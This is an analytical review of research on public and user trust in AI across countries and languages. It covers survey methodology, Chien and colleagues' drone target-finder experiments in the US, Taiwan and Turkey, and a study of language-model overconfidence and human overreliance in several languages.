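The Canadian results suggest that something like this happened. In Gallup's survey, 64% of Canadians who knew of AI were worried, but positive feelings were still more common than negative ones, so more than a quarter of this group must have reported both. In Pew's 2026 survey, 50% of Canadians were more concerned than excited. Both results are from Canada, so the mix of countries surveyed can't explain the difference.

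Question wording matters less where opinion is lopsided. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that asked about AI in different ways. All five found more negative than positive views, though the size of the gap varied with the wording. In Pew's survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse.

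The mix of countries probably accounts for some of the overall contrast. Gallup's first release did not include Australia, where concern was higher than in any other country in Pew's 2026 survey, and Diego-Rosell said he had not yet seen results for Germany or France. Gallup also asked its attitude questions only of people who had heard of AI, who made up just 12% of adults in Malawi, while Pew reports shares of all adults. In Bangladesh, excitement led concern with just 10%, so more than 80% of people took neither side. A country can count as positive in either survey because of the views of a small minority.

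Differences in how the two organisations recruited respondents probably matter least. In 2025, Pew Research Center interviewed people by phone in 13 countries and face to face in ten, and used panels of randomly recruited people in Australia and the United States. Gallup evidently also reached people with little contact with technology, since it found so few Malawians who knew of AI. A pollster would have to ask the same people both sets of questions to measure each influence exactly.

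### When the same score means the same attitude

Researchers usually check whether scores mean the same thing in every country (measurement invariance) with a scale made up of several questions, and describe a person's answer to each question as

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error.

Here trust is the underlying attitude, which nobody can observe directly. The loading is how much the answer rises when trust rises by one point, and the intercept is the answer that someone with zero trust would give on average. There are three main levels of invariance, each stricter than the last:

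- Configural invariance: the same questions group together in each country, so that they appear to measure the same thing.
- Metric invariance: the loadings are also equal, so a one-point rise in trust moves the answers by the same amount everywhere.
- Scalar invariance: the intercepts are equal as well, so people with the same trust give the same answers on average.

Researchers need scalar invariance to compare average trust in Nigeria and Finland, but only metric invariance to compare how sensitive trust is to a system's reliability. This is because the intercept cancels out when they subtract a person's answer about a poor system from the same person's answer about a good one. An experiment that varies a system's reliability can therefore support comparisons of sensitivity between countries even when a survey cannot support comparisons of average trust.

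To test for invariance, researchers fit the model to all countries at once, force the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal across countries, and check whether the fit gets much worse. They can't run this test on a poll that measures trust with a single question, because there are no other questions to compare it with.

The test detects a question that works differently from the others in one country, perhaps because of a bad translation. But if people in that country give higher answers to every question for reasons other than trust, the model may treat the increase as extra trust.

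### How answering habits create a gap

Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, and others favour the ends of a scale. If these habits are more common in some countries than in others, measured trust can differ between countries even when attitudes do not.

Suppose three countries have identical attitudes. In each, 40% of people are mildly willing to trust AI, 30% are neutral and 30% are mildly unwilling. They answer on the Melbourne survey's scale from 1 to 7. In country A, these groups choose 5, 4 and 3. In country B, half of the neutral people choose 5 and half of the unwilling people choose 4, because they prefer to agree. In country C, the willing people choose 7 and the unwilling people choose 1.

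| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat willing (5 to 7) | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| Completely willing (7) | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Average score | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

Reporting the share of people who are "at least somewhat willing" would make B look 15 points more trusting than A. Reporting only the share who are "completely willing" would put C 40 points ahead of both. Gallup's figure for strong trust in AI's accuracy is more prone to the second distortion, and the Melbourne headline figure is more prone to the first.

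Questions worded in opposite directions help researchers account for respondents' habit of agreeing with whatever they are asked. Someone who agrees both that they would rely on an AI system and that they would be wary of it shows this habit. Gallup's separate questions about positive and negative feelings offer some of the same protection, since a person who says yes to everything raises both totals.

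### People whom online surveys miss

Even comparable answers can mislead if they come from different parts of each population. In its 2025 survey, Pew Research Center found that people with less education were generally more concerned about AI, and people who were online almost constantly were more likely to be mainly excited. Online surveys overrepresent educated, urban, connected people, especially in countries where fewer people are online.

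Suppose that in each of two countries, 70% of regular internet users and 40% of other adults trust AI. If regular users make up 90% of adults in the first country and 30% in the second, the true national figures are 67% and 49%. An online survey would find 70% in both, which is 3 points too high in the first country and 21 in the second. This bias would exaggerate trust most in poorer countries, where the Melbourne survey found trust highest. Adjusting for education makes the people in the sample more comparable, but it can't supply the views of people the survey never reached.

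Panels that anyone can join also have a problem with careless or insincere answers. Roser cites one such poll in which a fifth of American adults under 30 endorsed the statement that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to randomly recruited people of that age, and only 3% agreed.

### A trust scale for several cultures, and other remedies

Researchers have tried to build a questionnaire on trust in automation that works across cultures. *Cross-Country Validation of a Cultural Scale in Measuring Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) tested one with people from the United States, Germany, Taiwan and Turkey and concluded that it measured trust reliably in all of them. *The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation* (Chien, 2016) refined the questionnaire in studies with about 1,000 participants, some recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon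 Mechanical Turk and others for experiments in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey.

Chien's scale has three parts. Performance expectancy covers how useful people think the automation is and whether they see an advantage in using it. Process transparency covers whether they find it understandable, easy to use and reliable. Purpose influence covers whether they have faith in it and think it is benevolent. Two countries could have the same total score for different reasons, one because people find the automation useful and the other because they have faith in it.

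Consistent answers within each country show that the questions belong together, but not that equal scores in different countries mean equal trust. Chien therefore also tested measurement invariance and checked whether scores were related to what people did in a simulator, a link that a habit of ticking high numbers would not explain. He concluded that the scale can measure trust effectively across cultures. It is therefore a better tool than an untested questionnaire, though crowdsourcing workers and experimental volunteers can't show how trusting a whole country is.

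Anchoring vignettes deal with answering habits more directly. Respondents rate their own trust, then the trust of a fictional person who is the same for everyone, such as a woman who lets an AI system book her travel but checks every payment. Suppose someone in country A rates themselves 5 and the woman 4, while someone in country B rates both 6. The second person has the higher raw score, but only the first claims to be more trusting than the woman. The method assumes that people judge themselves and the woman by the same standard, and that the story means the same thing everywhere. The second assumption fails if booking systems work well in one country but often lose reservations in the other, because it takes more trust to let an unreliable system book.

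Researchers can avoid rating scales by measuring how much people in each country rely on the same system, but these measurements can also be hard to compare. A $5 reward for correct answers is worth more where wages are low, so people there may check the system's advice more carefully. Researchers can set rewards in proportion to local wages and check that people in each country find the task about equally hard without the system's help.

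## A drone-control experiment in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey

*The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that varied a machine's reliability to measure how sensitive students in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey were to it. The students controlled simulated drones with the help of an automatic target finder, which was right 80% of the time for half of them and 60% of the time for the rest. They all used the same software, so differences between the countries' results could not come from the systems available there. The Turkish students trusted the target finder least, but they checked it least and were the most likely to accept its mistakes.

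### Two theories of culture

The predictions came from two theories about how people treat one another. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, scored countries using questionnaires that IBM employees answered between 1967 and 1973. Chien and colleagues used three of his dimensions. Power distance is how far people accept inequalities of power. Individualism is how far people look after themselves and their close family, rather than belonging to a larger group that protects them in return for loyalty. Uncertainty avoidance is how uncomfortable people are with unknown or ambiguous situations.

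| Hofstede's scores | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 40 | 58 | 66 |
| Individualism | 91 | 17 | 37 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 46 | 69 | 85 |

The psychologists Angela Leung and Dov Cohen proposed the second theory in 2011. It sorts cultures into three types by where people get their sense of worth. In dignity cultures, which the theory places in Western Europe and North America, people judge themselves by their own standards. The law enforces agreements, so they tend to trust strangers until they have a reason not to. In face cultures, common in East Asia, people's worth depends on how others see them within a stable hierarchy. Families, communities and the state monitor behaviour, so people can cooperate without much trust. In honour cultures, which the theory places in the Middle East, Latin America and the Mediterranean, people have to claim respect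 and defend it. Hierarchies are unstable and people have little confidence in institutions, so they guard against anyone who might take advantage of them.

Chien and colleagues chose the United States, Taiwan and Turkey to represent dignity, face and honour cultures, and derived ten hypotheses. They predicted that Americans would start with the most trust, and that students in all three countries would trust an unreliable aid less. Taiwanese students might still rely on such an aid if they saw it as an authority, and would recover their trust fastest after a failure. Turkish students would take longest to build trust, check the aid more than Americans did, and either abandon it after a failure or come back to it slowly. The theory therefore predicts that Turkish users will err by rejecting good advice rather than by accepting bad advice.

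### How the experiment worked

The experiment included 120 students from one university in each country. All had gone to school in that country and had never supervised drones. Each student had to steer five simulated drones clear of hazards and each other while also deciding whether to attack when a drone reached its destination. The 2018 paper covers the attack decisions.

When a drone arrived, the student saw a blurry picture and looked for a particular target in it. The target finder coloured the picture's border red if a target was likely, yellow if there might be one and green if there probably wasn't. It also drew a box around the suspected target when the border was red or yellow. The student could attack, declare the scene safe, or wait three seconds for a sharper picture. The software then showed whether the decision was correct, so students could learn how good the target finder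 was, unlike the people in the skin-lesion study.

Red and green signals were right 80% of the time for everyone. Yellow signals were right 80% of the time in the high-reliability condition and 20% in the low-reliability condition, where all the extra errors were false alarms. If the three colours were equally common, overall reliability in the low-reliability condition was (80 + 20 + 80) / 3 = 60%.

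A yellow border that is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as one that is right 80% of the time, provided the user realises that it means "probably no target". A student who worked this out could follow red and green, go against yellow, and still be right 80% of the time. A well-calibrated student would have distrusted only yellow, but the questionnaire measured trust in the target finder as a whole.

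Each student worked at one level of reliability, with 60 students per level in each country. They rated their trust in automation before a 20-minute training session, then completed two 10-minute sessions, one with slow drones and one with drones that flew twice as fast. After each of these two sessions, they rated their trust in the target finder.

### Trust before and after using the target finder

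Initial trust followed the predicted order. The scores below are out of 5 and come from the cross-cultural questionnaire that Chien helped develop and validate.

| Initial trust in automation | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves performance | 3.58 | 3.77 | 3.53 |
| Provides good information | 4.02 | 3.82 | 3.07 |
| Helps with workload, effort and risk | 3.46 | 2.86 | 3.18 |
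| Average | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |

About three quarters of the gap between the American and Turkish averages comes from the questions about information. Turkish students thought automation was almost as useful as American students did, but they had much less confidence in the information it provided. Chien and colleagues connect this with weak faith in institutions in honour cultures. However, the English questionnaire printed with the paper uses a smartphone as its example of automation, and asks whether the information it provides is sufficient and of high quality. If the Turkish students answered the same questions, a simpler explanation for some of the gap could be what they were able to find on their phones in Turkish.

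Students with the more reliable target finder trusted it more. By a rough calculation from the published test statistics, the difference was about a third of a standard deviation, and reliability accounted for about 3% of the variation in trust. Country accounted for 2% to 5%, depending on the drones' speed. Turkish students' trust was still the lowest after they had used the target finder. Taiwanese and Turkish students, but not Americans, also trusted it more when the drones flew faster, although its reliability had not changed. This could indicate poorer calibration, but faster drones also meant more decisions and more feedback.

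Taiwanese students trusted the better target finder significantly more than Turkish students did, but the gap for the worse one was not significant. This doesn't show that reliability matters more to Taiwanese users, because a gap of nearly the same size can be significant in one condition and just miss significance in another. The direct test is an interaction, which tests whether the effect of reliability on trust differs between countries by more than chance would produce. Chien and colleagues report this test for checking but not for trust. *Influence of Cultural Factors in Dynamic Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper on the same experiment, doesn't report it for trust either.

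With 60 students per group, the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two countries only if the effect of reliability on trust differed between them by at least half a standard deviation, which is more than the average effect itself. The experiment found lower baseline trust in Turkey but left open whether sensitivity to reliability differs between the countries.

### Accuracy, checking and overreliance

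The students' decisions give a fuller picture than their ratings.

| Share of decisions | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the 80% target finder | 84% | 81% | 78% |
| Correct, with the 60% target finder | 80% | 79% | 75% |
| Checked against a sharper picture | 48% | 51% | 42% |
| Overrelied after the first failure | 33% | 34% | 45% |
| Underrelied after the first failure | 11% | 11% | 15% |

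A student who followed every signal would have dropped from 80% correct to 60% when the target finder got worse. Accuracy fell by only two to four points in all three countries, so students must have corrected many of the extra false alarms, either by learning to discount yellow or by looking carefully at the pictures. This is the experiment's best evidence on calibrated reliance, and the three countries look similar on this measure. They differ more in overall accuracy. With the better target finder, Turkish students would have scored slightly higher if they had followed every signal.

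The cultural theory correctly predicted the Turkish students' attitude but was wrong about much of their behaviour. They checked less than the other two groups, although people from an honour culture were expected to be the most vigilant. The gap was largest for yellow signals, where a check was most useful in the low-reliability condition. Another hypothesis predicted that the Turkish students would abandon the target finder after its first failure, but they didn't. The paper's abstract describes the results as consistent with ten cultural hypotheses, but in the discussion Chien and colleagues report that three failed, including these two.

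The overreliance figures are hard to reconcile with the target finder's intended accuracy, which was 60% or 80%. On the decisions after the first failure, Turkish students followed the target finder 62% of the time. They followed wrong advice on 45% of the decisions, so they followed right advice on 17%. They rejected right advice on another 15%, which means the target finder must have been right on only 32% of these decisions. The same calculation gives 34% for the American students and 42% for the Taiwanese students. Either these decisions were far from typical, or the researchers calculated the rates in a way that doesn't match their definitions.

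The 45% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Turkish students follow bad advice in general, but the direction of the difference is more certain. Over whole sessions, Turkish students agreed with red and yellow alarms about as often as the other students did, but they followed fewer correct alarms than the others and rejected fewer false ones than the Americans.

### Why a better aid gets more agreement

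The target finder's reliability had a much larger effect on compliance, which means agreeing with a red or yellow alarm, than on trust. It accounted for 77% of the variation in compliance that the other factors left unexplained. This does not necessarily show that students adjusted their reliance to the target finder's quality, because Chien and colleagues measured compliance as a share of all alarms. A student who looks at the pictures will agree more often with a target finder that is right more often, even without relying on it.

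Suppose a student follows 90% of correct alarms and 30% of false ones, whichever target finder they use. The better finder is correct in 80 of every 100 alarms, and the worse one in 50 if red and yellow are equally common.

| Out of 100 alarms | 80% target finder | 60% target finder |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms followed | 72 | 45 |
| False alarms followed | 6 | 15 |
| Total followed | 78 | 60 |
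| False alarms rejected | 14 | 35 |

Compliance falls by 18 points, and the student seems to catch more than twice as many false alarms, although the student has not changed. Chien and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem, noting that students probably rejected more false alarms in the low-reliability condition because there were more of them. To find out whether students became more sceptical, they would have needed to compare the shares of correct alarms and of false alarms that students followed in each condition. The problem does not affect comparisons between countries, because students in all three had the same mixture of correct and false alarms.

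### Counting each student twice

Most of the tests also appear to treat a student's two sessions as if they came from two different people. These tests have 672 "error degrees of freedom", which is the number of observations minus the number of group averages estimated. The 360 students completed 720 sessions, which fell into 48 groups (three countries, two levels of reliability, four versions of the navigation aid and two speeds), and 720 − 48 = 672. With one observation per student and 24 groups, the figure would have been 336.

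Students who trust the target finder in their first session will probably trust it in their second, so the second session adds less information than a new student would. The tests that compare countries or levels of reliability use the F statistic, which measures how far a difference exceeds chance variation. If results from the two sessions have a correlation of *r*, these tests overstate F by a factor of 1 + *r*, which is at most 2.

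The main results remain significant even when F is halved. For the effect of reliability on trust, F falls from 19.1 to 9.5, well above the significance threshold of about 3.9. For the differences between countries, F falls from 7.9 to 3.9 for checking and from 7.1 to 3.6 for overreliance after the first failure, both above their threshold of about 3.0.

The only reported test of whether reliability affects checking differently across countries gave a less robust result. Taiwanese students checked 55% of the time with the better target finder and 47% with the worse one, while Americans and Turks checked slightly more with the worse one. F for this interaction is 3.4, which drops below the significance threshold if *r*, the correlation between the same person's two sessions, is more than about 0.13. That correlation is usually much higher, so the pattern could easily be chance.

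### Possible reasons for the Turkish results

Chien and colleagues suggest that Turkish students did not understand the target finder well enough and depended more on their own abilities. The researchers recommend longer training and clearer displays for users from honour cultures.

The Turkish students may also have had less practice with computers. *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) analyses the navigation half of the experiment and reports that students used a computer for about 31 hours a week in Taiwan, 25 in the United States and 18 in Turkey. The countries rank in the same order for checking. With only three countries, a match like this has a one in six chance of happening by luck, but the navigation results also point to a difference in skill. Some students had to keep their drones apart without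 automatic help, so trust in automation cannot explain their results. The Turkish students in this group also did worse, though the difference between countries was only just significant.

A difference in skill would help explain the Turkish results. A student who struggles to make out a car in a blurry picture will agree with many false alarms by honest mistake. The software did not ask for the student's own answer before it showed the box, so nobody can tell which errors students accepted from the software and which they would have made alone. Students who were slow with the controls may also have felt too busy to check. But doubling the drones' speed did not significantly reduce checking, which is some evidence against this last explanation.

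In the navigation task, the Turkish students relied too little on a path planner, although they relied too much on another aid in the same sessions. The planner offered to reroute drones that were on course to collide. Its routes always worked, but the warnings that triggered it were wrong 10% of the time. Accepting every offer would have prevented all damage from collisions between drones and caused only a few unnecessary detours. The students accepted only 22% of the offers when the planner gave no reason for them, and used it about three times as often when the map also highlighted the coming collision.

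Taiwanese students accepted about twice as many unexplained routes as the other two groups, though they trusted the planner no more than the Americans did. Chien and colleagues describe this as automation bias and attribute it to respect for authority. But the planner's offers were nearly always worth accepting, so the Taiwanese students made better use of it than the other groups did.

### One country for each culture

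Even if culture caused the Turkish results, the experiment could not show that honour was the part of culture responsible. Turkey was the only honour culture in it, and Turkey differs from the United States in language, income, schooling and much else. Testing more students at the same university would produce a more precise figure for that university but would not help predict what students in Egypt or Brazil would do. In the navigation paper, Chien and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out differences between the student populations unrelated to national culture. The Americans, for example, studied information science, while the others studied business.

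The researchers had no validated way to measure whether individual students held dignity, face or honour norms. They did measure Hofstede's dimensions for each student, and the answers did not match his national scores, which came from IBM employees around 1970. Chien, Lewis and colleagues report in *Relation between Trust Attitudes Toward Automation, Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions, and Big Five Personality Traits* (2016) that the American students had the highest uncertainty avoidance of the three groups, although Hofstede's scores put the United States lowest. Turkey has the highest power distance of the three countries in the national scores, but the Turkish students had the lowest.

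The students' own scores on Hofstede's dimensions also explained little of their trust. Across the whole sample, individualism and uncertainty avoidance each accounted for less than 4% of the variation in initial trust, and power distance for less than 1%. In Taiwan, none of the three was significantly related to trust. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), a study of American and Chinese users, nevertheless cites the 2018 paper as evidence that all three shape trust.

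Countries grouped as one type in the theory can also differ from each other. In *Trust in AI among Middle Eastern CS Students* (2026), about 200 students in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan rated their overall trust in AI, and the national averages ranged from 2.91 to 3.36 out of 5. That spread of 0.45 is slightly larger than the 0.43 gap in initial trust between the American and Turkish students. The comparison is rough because the questionnaires differ and the samples are small. But if neighbouring honour cultures can differ by this much, a single gap between Turkey and the United States is weak evidence about honour and dignity.

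### Life-and-death decisions in India and the OECD

Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023), in *From OECD to India*, also put people in charge of simulated drones, but compared advice from an AI with advice from a human expert. They recruited 302 people in India and 351 in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Almost three quarters of the OECD answers came from Europe.

Participants either rescued people or defended against terrorist attacks. For each decision, they had 30 seconds to choose among three options that traded off the number of lives at stake against the chance of success. A similar choice could be between a 90% chance of saving 10 people and a 40% chance of saving 30. The second option saves more people on average (12 rather than 9), but the first is much more likely to save somebody. Everyone made four decisions with the AI and four with the human expert. Some participants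 decided for themselves after receiving advice, while others supervised the expert's decision and could step in.

The averages below, on a scale that goes up to 7, come from adding up the coefficients in the published regression.

| Trust | India | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability | 5.22 | 5.66 |
| Human expert's ability | 5.46 | 5.14 |
| AI's morals | 4.99 | 4.35 |
| Human expert's morals | 5.64 | 4.98 |
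| AI overall | 5.11 | 5.32 |
| Human expert overall | 5.55 | 5.09 |

OECD participants thought the AI was more capable than the human expert but less moral, while Indian participants rated the human higher on both. (Agrawal and colleagues write at one point that moral trust was lower in India, but their regression shows the reverse.) Overall, Indians trusted the AI slightly less than OECD participants did, but in the 47-country survey they were far more willing to trust AI than people in advanced economies. A country's ranking on general trust may therefore not hold for a particular task.

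None of these differences in trust showed up in behaviour. At the start of the game, participants followed the AI's advice about half the time (51% in the OECD sample and 54% in the Indian one), and in both samples they followed the human expert equally often. OECD participants followed more of the advice as the game went on, while Indian participants' reliance stayed roughly level.

The two samples differed most on who was responsible for the outcome. On a seven-point scale, Indian participants rated the AI's responsibility at 4.5, while OECD participants rated it at 2.6. Indians also held the AI's programmers (4.9 against 3.6) and sellers (4.7 against 3.6) more responsible, although participants in both samples rated their own responsibility at nearly 6. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people in a collectivist society spread responsibility over everyone involved, and hypothesize that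 this includes the machine.

The Indian participants were older than the OECD participants (35 against 25 on average), less likely to be women (24% against 58%) and more likely to have studied mathematics (81% against 36%). The differences in trust remained after the researchers adjusted for such characteristics. They could not adjust for how they recruited people, because all the Indians came from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and all the others from a rival, Prolific. The experiment also can't show which group relied on the AI more appropriately, because it had no objectively right answers. The experts recommended the safer option half the time and the one with the higher expected value the other half.

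### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies cover more countries or measure reliance in new ways, but they vary the adviser or the advice rather than the AI's accuracy. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries who received moral advice from a human or an AI. They generally trusted the human more, but still moved their own judgements towards the AI's advice. As in the drone experiments, people relied on the AI despite their low trust in it.

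*Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision Making* places cultures on a scale from loose to tight, where tight cultures have stricter social norms, instead of sorting them into types. It collected responses to written scenarios from 172 managers in seven countries. Managers from tighter cultures relied more on AI, and a government endorsement of AI increased their reliance further. Comparing seven countries on one scale is better than using one country to represent each type, but it leaves only about 25 managers per country. The effect of the endorsement also suggests that culture and institutions may work together, which would make it hard to treat them as competing explanations.

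How well an AI's output suits local habits can matter too. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Japanese and American participants edited AI-written drafts in either a direct or an indirect style. On a 0-to-1 measure of how much of the draft people kept, Japanese participants scored 0.90 with the indirect style, which is closer to Japanese convention, and 0.87 with the direct one. Americans scored about 0.94 with both. So although Chien and colleagues gave everyone the same software, it may not have suited everyone equally well.

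In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) propose a design that could address one of the main gaps in the drone experiment. They plan to measure each participant's dignity, face and honour norms instead of inferring them from nationality. Participants will share a sorting game with a robot that sorts 20%, 50% or 80% of its pieces in time, and can change at any time how much of the work they give it. Only about 100 Americans will take part, so the study can test whether honour norms predict reliance but not whether countries differ.

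In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants completed 300 trials while an automated aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in six steps, or fell from 100% to 50%. They rated their trust every ten trials, and thirty ratings per person are enough to estimate how strongly each participant's trust follows reliability. If researchers ran this design in several countries of each cultural type, they could compare these estimates across cultures.

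## How language models express confidence in different languages

A chatbot's accuracy and wording can both change with the user's language, whereas the students in the drone experiment all used the same software, with coloured signals that were equally reliable in every country. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often three models were wrong when they sounded certain, and how readily people relied on certain-sounding wording. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, they estimate that the risk of a user relying on a confident but wrong answer is about 1.57 times as high in Japanese as in English. More of that difference comes from the model's errors than from people's reliance.

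### Expressions of certainty and doubt

Phrases such as "I think" and "it is definitely" are called epistemic markers because they signal how sure a speaker is. According to the linguistic research that Rathi and colleagues review, English and French speakers mostly use moderate markers such as "I'm pretty sure", Japanese speakers often use weak ones such as "maybe", and German and Mandarin speakers use strong ones more often. If Japanese speakers often hear "I think" from people who are quite sure, they have good reason to give it less weight.

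Rathi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on the same 7,494 questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Models rarely add epistemic markers unprompted, so each prompt included ten sample answers, half expressing certainty and half uncertainty. Three runs produced 22,482 answers per language. Three people per language rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7, with 1 and 2 counting as weak and 6 and 7 as strong. Classifiers trained on these ratings labelled Llama's phrases.

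The models' wording broadly followed the habits of human speakers. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's confidence markers were weak. Strong markers made up 42% of the total in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

The table shows each model's accuracy and its overconfidence rate, the share of its strongly worded answers that were wrong. The two Llama models have 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

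| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, GPT-4o | 81% | 76% | 78% | 77% |
| Accuracy, Llama 70B | 67% | 58% | 34% | 46% |
| Accuracy, Llama 8B | 59% | 37% | 23% | 31% |
| Overconfidence, GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Overconfidence, Llama 70B | 36% | 43% | 66% | 53% |
| Overconfidence, Llama 8B | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

All three models were most accurate and least overconfident in English. GPT-4o was most overconfident in Mandarin, at 18%. The smaller Llama model's German score was below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Llama officially supports German, so the German test may have been faulty as well as the model.

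GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong markers of confidence, so its wording gave readers some indication of whether an answer was correct. Llama was about equally accurate whichever marker it used, so its hedges were little help in judging its answers.

### How bilingual people responded to the wording

To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues paired English with French, German or Japanese and recruited 45 people for each pair. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak markers in it. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with the opening words of an AI's response, such as "It is most likely", but not the answer itself. The person then chose either to use the AI's response or to look the answer up later.

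In every language, people relied more on answers with strong markers of confidence than on answers with weaker ones. The Japanese speakers relied more on answers in Japanese than in English at every marker strength, even when the answer expressed doubt. The German speakers relied less on answers with strong markers in German than in English, while French markers had about the same effect as English ones.

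Part of the Japanese result may come from how the raters sorted the phrases. One of GPT-4o's most common weak phrases in Japanese translates literally as "I think it is X", which raters counted as moderate in French and German. If Japanese speakers routinely end sentences with this phrase, they may rely on answers that contain it because they barely notice it as a hedge.

Relying on hedged answers isn't necessarily a mistake. GPT-4o got about 23% of the Japanese questions wrong and hedged 59% of the Japanese answers in which it used a marker. If the answers with markers were as accurate as its Japanese answers overall, about 23 of every 100 were wrong and 59 were hedged. Even if all 23 wrong answers were hedged, the other 36 hedged answers (61%) were right. A user who looked up every hedged answer would mostly be checking correct ones.

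### The overreliance risk

Rathi and colleagues define overreliance risk as

overreliance risk = share of confident answers people rely on × share of confident answers that are wrong.

For GPT-4o, this is 66.34% × 11.26% = 7.47% in English and 78.91% × 14.85% = 11.72% in Japanese. The lower half of the table divides each figure by the English one.

| GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese |
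|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on confident answers | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| Confident answers that were wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |
| Errors relative to English | 1 | 1.42 | 1.37 | 1.32 |
| Reliance relative to English | 1 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.19 |
| Risk relative to English | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.57 |

In Japanese, the model's errors multiply the risk by about 1.32 and people's reliance multiplies it by about 1.19, so errors account for about 61% of the difference on a logarithmic scale. In French and German, people relied on confident answers less than in English, but the risk was still higher because the model made more confident mistakes.

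The factor of 1.32 is also the product of two smaller factors. GPT-4o's overall error rate was about 1.2 times as high in Japanese as in English. Strong wording was also a slightly less reliable sign of correctness in Japanese, which accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.1. The model's lower accuracy in Japanese therefore explains more of the increase in confident mistakes than its choice of words does.

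For the smaller Llama model, the risk was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese, a ratio of 2.18. Rathi and colleagues used the same reliance figures for all three models, so all of the increase over GPT-4o's ratio comes from the Llama model's errors.

### One person in two languages

The Japanese speakers relied on equally confident wording to different extents in their two languages, so a fixed personal level of trust in AI can't fully explain differences in reliance. Comparing Japanese people with Americans could not have shown this, because any difference might have come from who took part.

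The design does not separate language from culture. Someone who grew up with two languages may have learned two sets of habits about when to believe a confident speaker, and reading Japanese may trigger the Japanese habits. The results do show that these habits, unlike a stable national temperament, can change within minutes in the same person.

The factor of 1.19, however, compares the reliance rate of the 45 Japanese speakers in Japanese with the average English rate of all three bilingual groups. If the groups were equal in size, their English rates must add up to about 199%. Suppose the French speakers relied on 57% of confident answers in English and the German speakers on 68%, which would fit the reported pattern. The Japanese speakers' English rate would then be 74%, and switching to Japanese would raise their reliance by a factor of only 1.07. The remaining factor of 1.12 would come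 from the Japanese speakers relying on the AI more than the other groups even in English, so disposition could still explain much of the 1.19.

The participants also probably had more international experience than most Japanese speakers, since they were all on the crowdsourcing site Prolific and rated their proficiency in both languages as advanced. Their high reliance therefore doesn't contradict Japan's low trust in the 47-country survey.

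### What the risk figure leaves out

The models made their errors on an academic exam, but people were choosing whether to rely on the models' answers to geography trivia. Rathi and colleagues did not measure how often GPT-4o would have answered the trivia correctly. If it knew nearly all the capitals, relying on it would have been sensible.

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong confident answer as on a right one. Suppose GPT-4o gives 100 confident answers in Japanese, of which 15 are wrong, and people rely on 79 of the 100. If they can't tell right from wrong, they will rely on about 12 wrong answers. If some of the mistakes look implausible, people might rely on only half of the wrong answers and 84% of the right ones, which would include 7 or 8 wrong answers. But the questions that models get wrong may be the ones that people know least about.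 If people relied on 90% of the wrong answers and 77% of the right ones, they would rely on 13 or 14 wrong answers. The total is about 79 in all three cases. Since participants never saw the answers, the experiment couldn't show which case is closest to the truth.

The figure covers only strongly worded answers, so it doesn't reflect Japanese speakers' tendency to discount hedges. It also leaves out plain answers, which have no marker. Despite the prompts, GPT-4o produced a usable marker in only 29% of its English answers, compared with 77% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. If plain English answers are wrong 19% of the time, which is GPT-4o's overall English error rate, and people rely on 66% of them, the risk is about 12.6%, higher than the figure for confident answers in Japanese. Ordinary chatbot use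 in English may therefore be riskier than the 7.47% figure suggests.

Translation could also have affected the results. Rathi and colleagues used Google Translate for the French, German and Mandarin exam questions, and the Japanese version was a machine translation checked by people. A bad translation makes a model look less accurate than it is. But *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which tested two models in 43 languages, found that machine-translated questions were no harder than human-translated ones. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared human translations with a language model's translations for 23 combinations of test and language. In all 23, the models scored higher on the language model's version, perhaps because it stayed closer to the English. Machine translation can therefore hide a gap between languages as well as create one.

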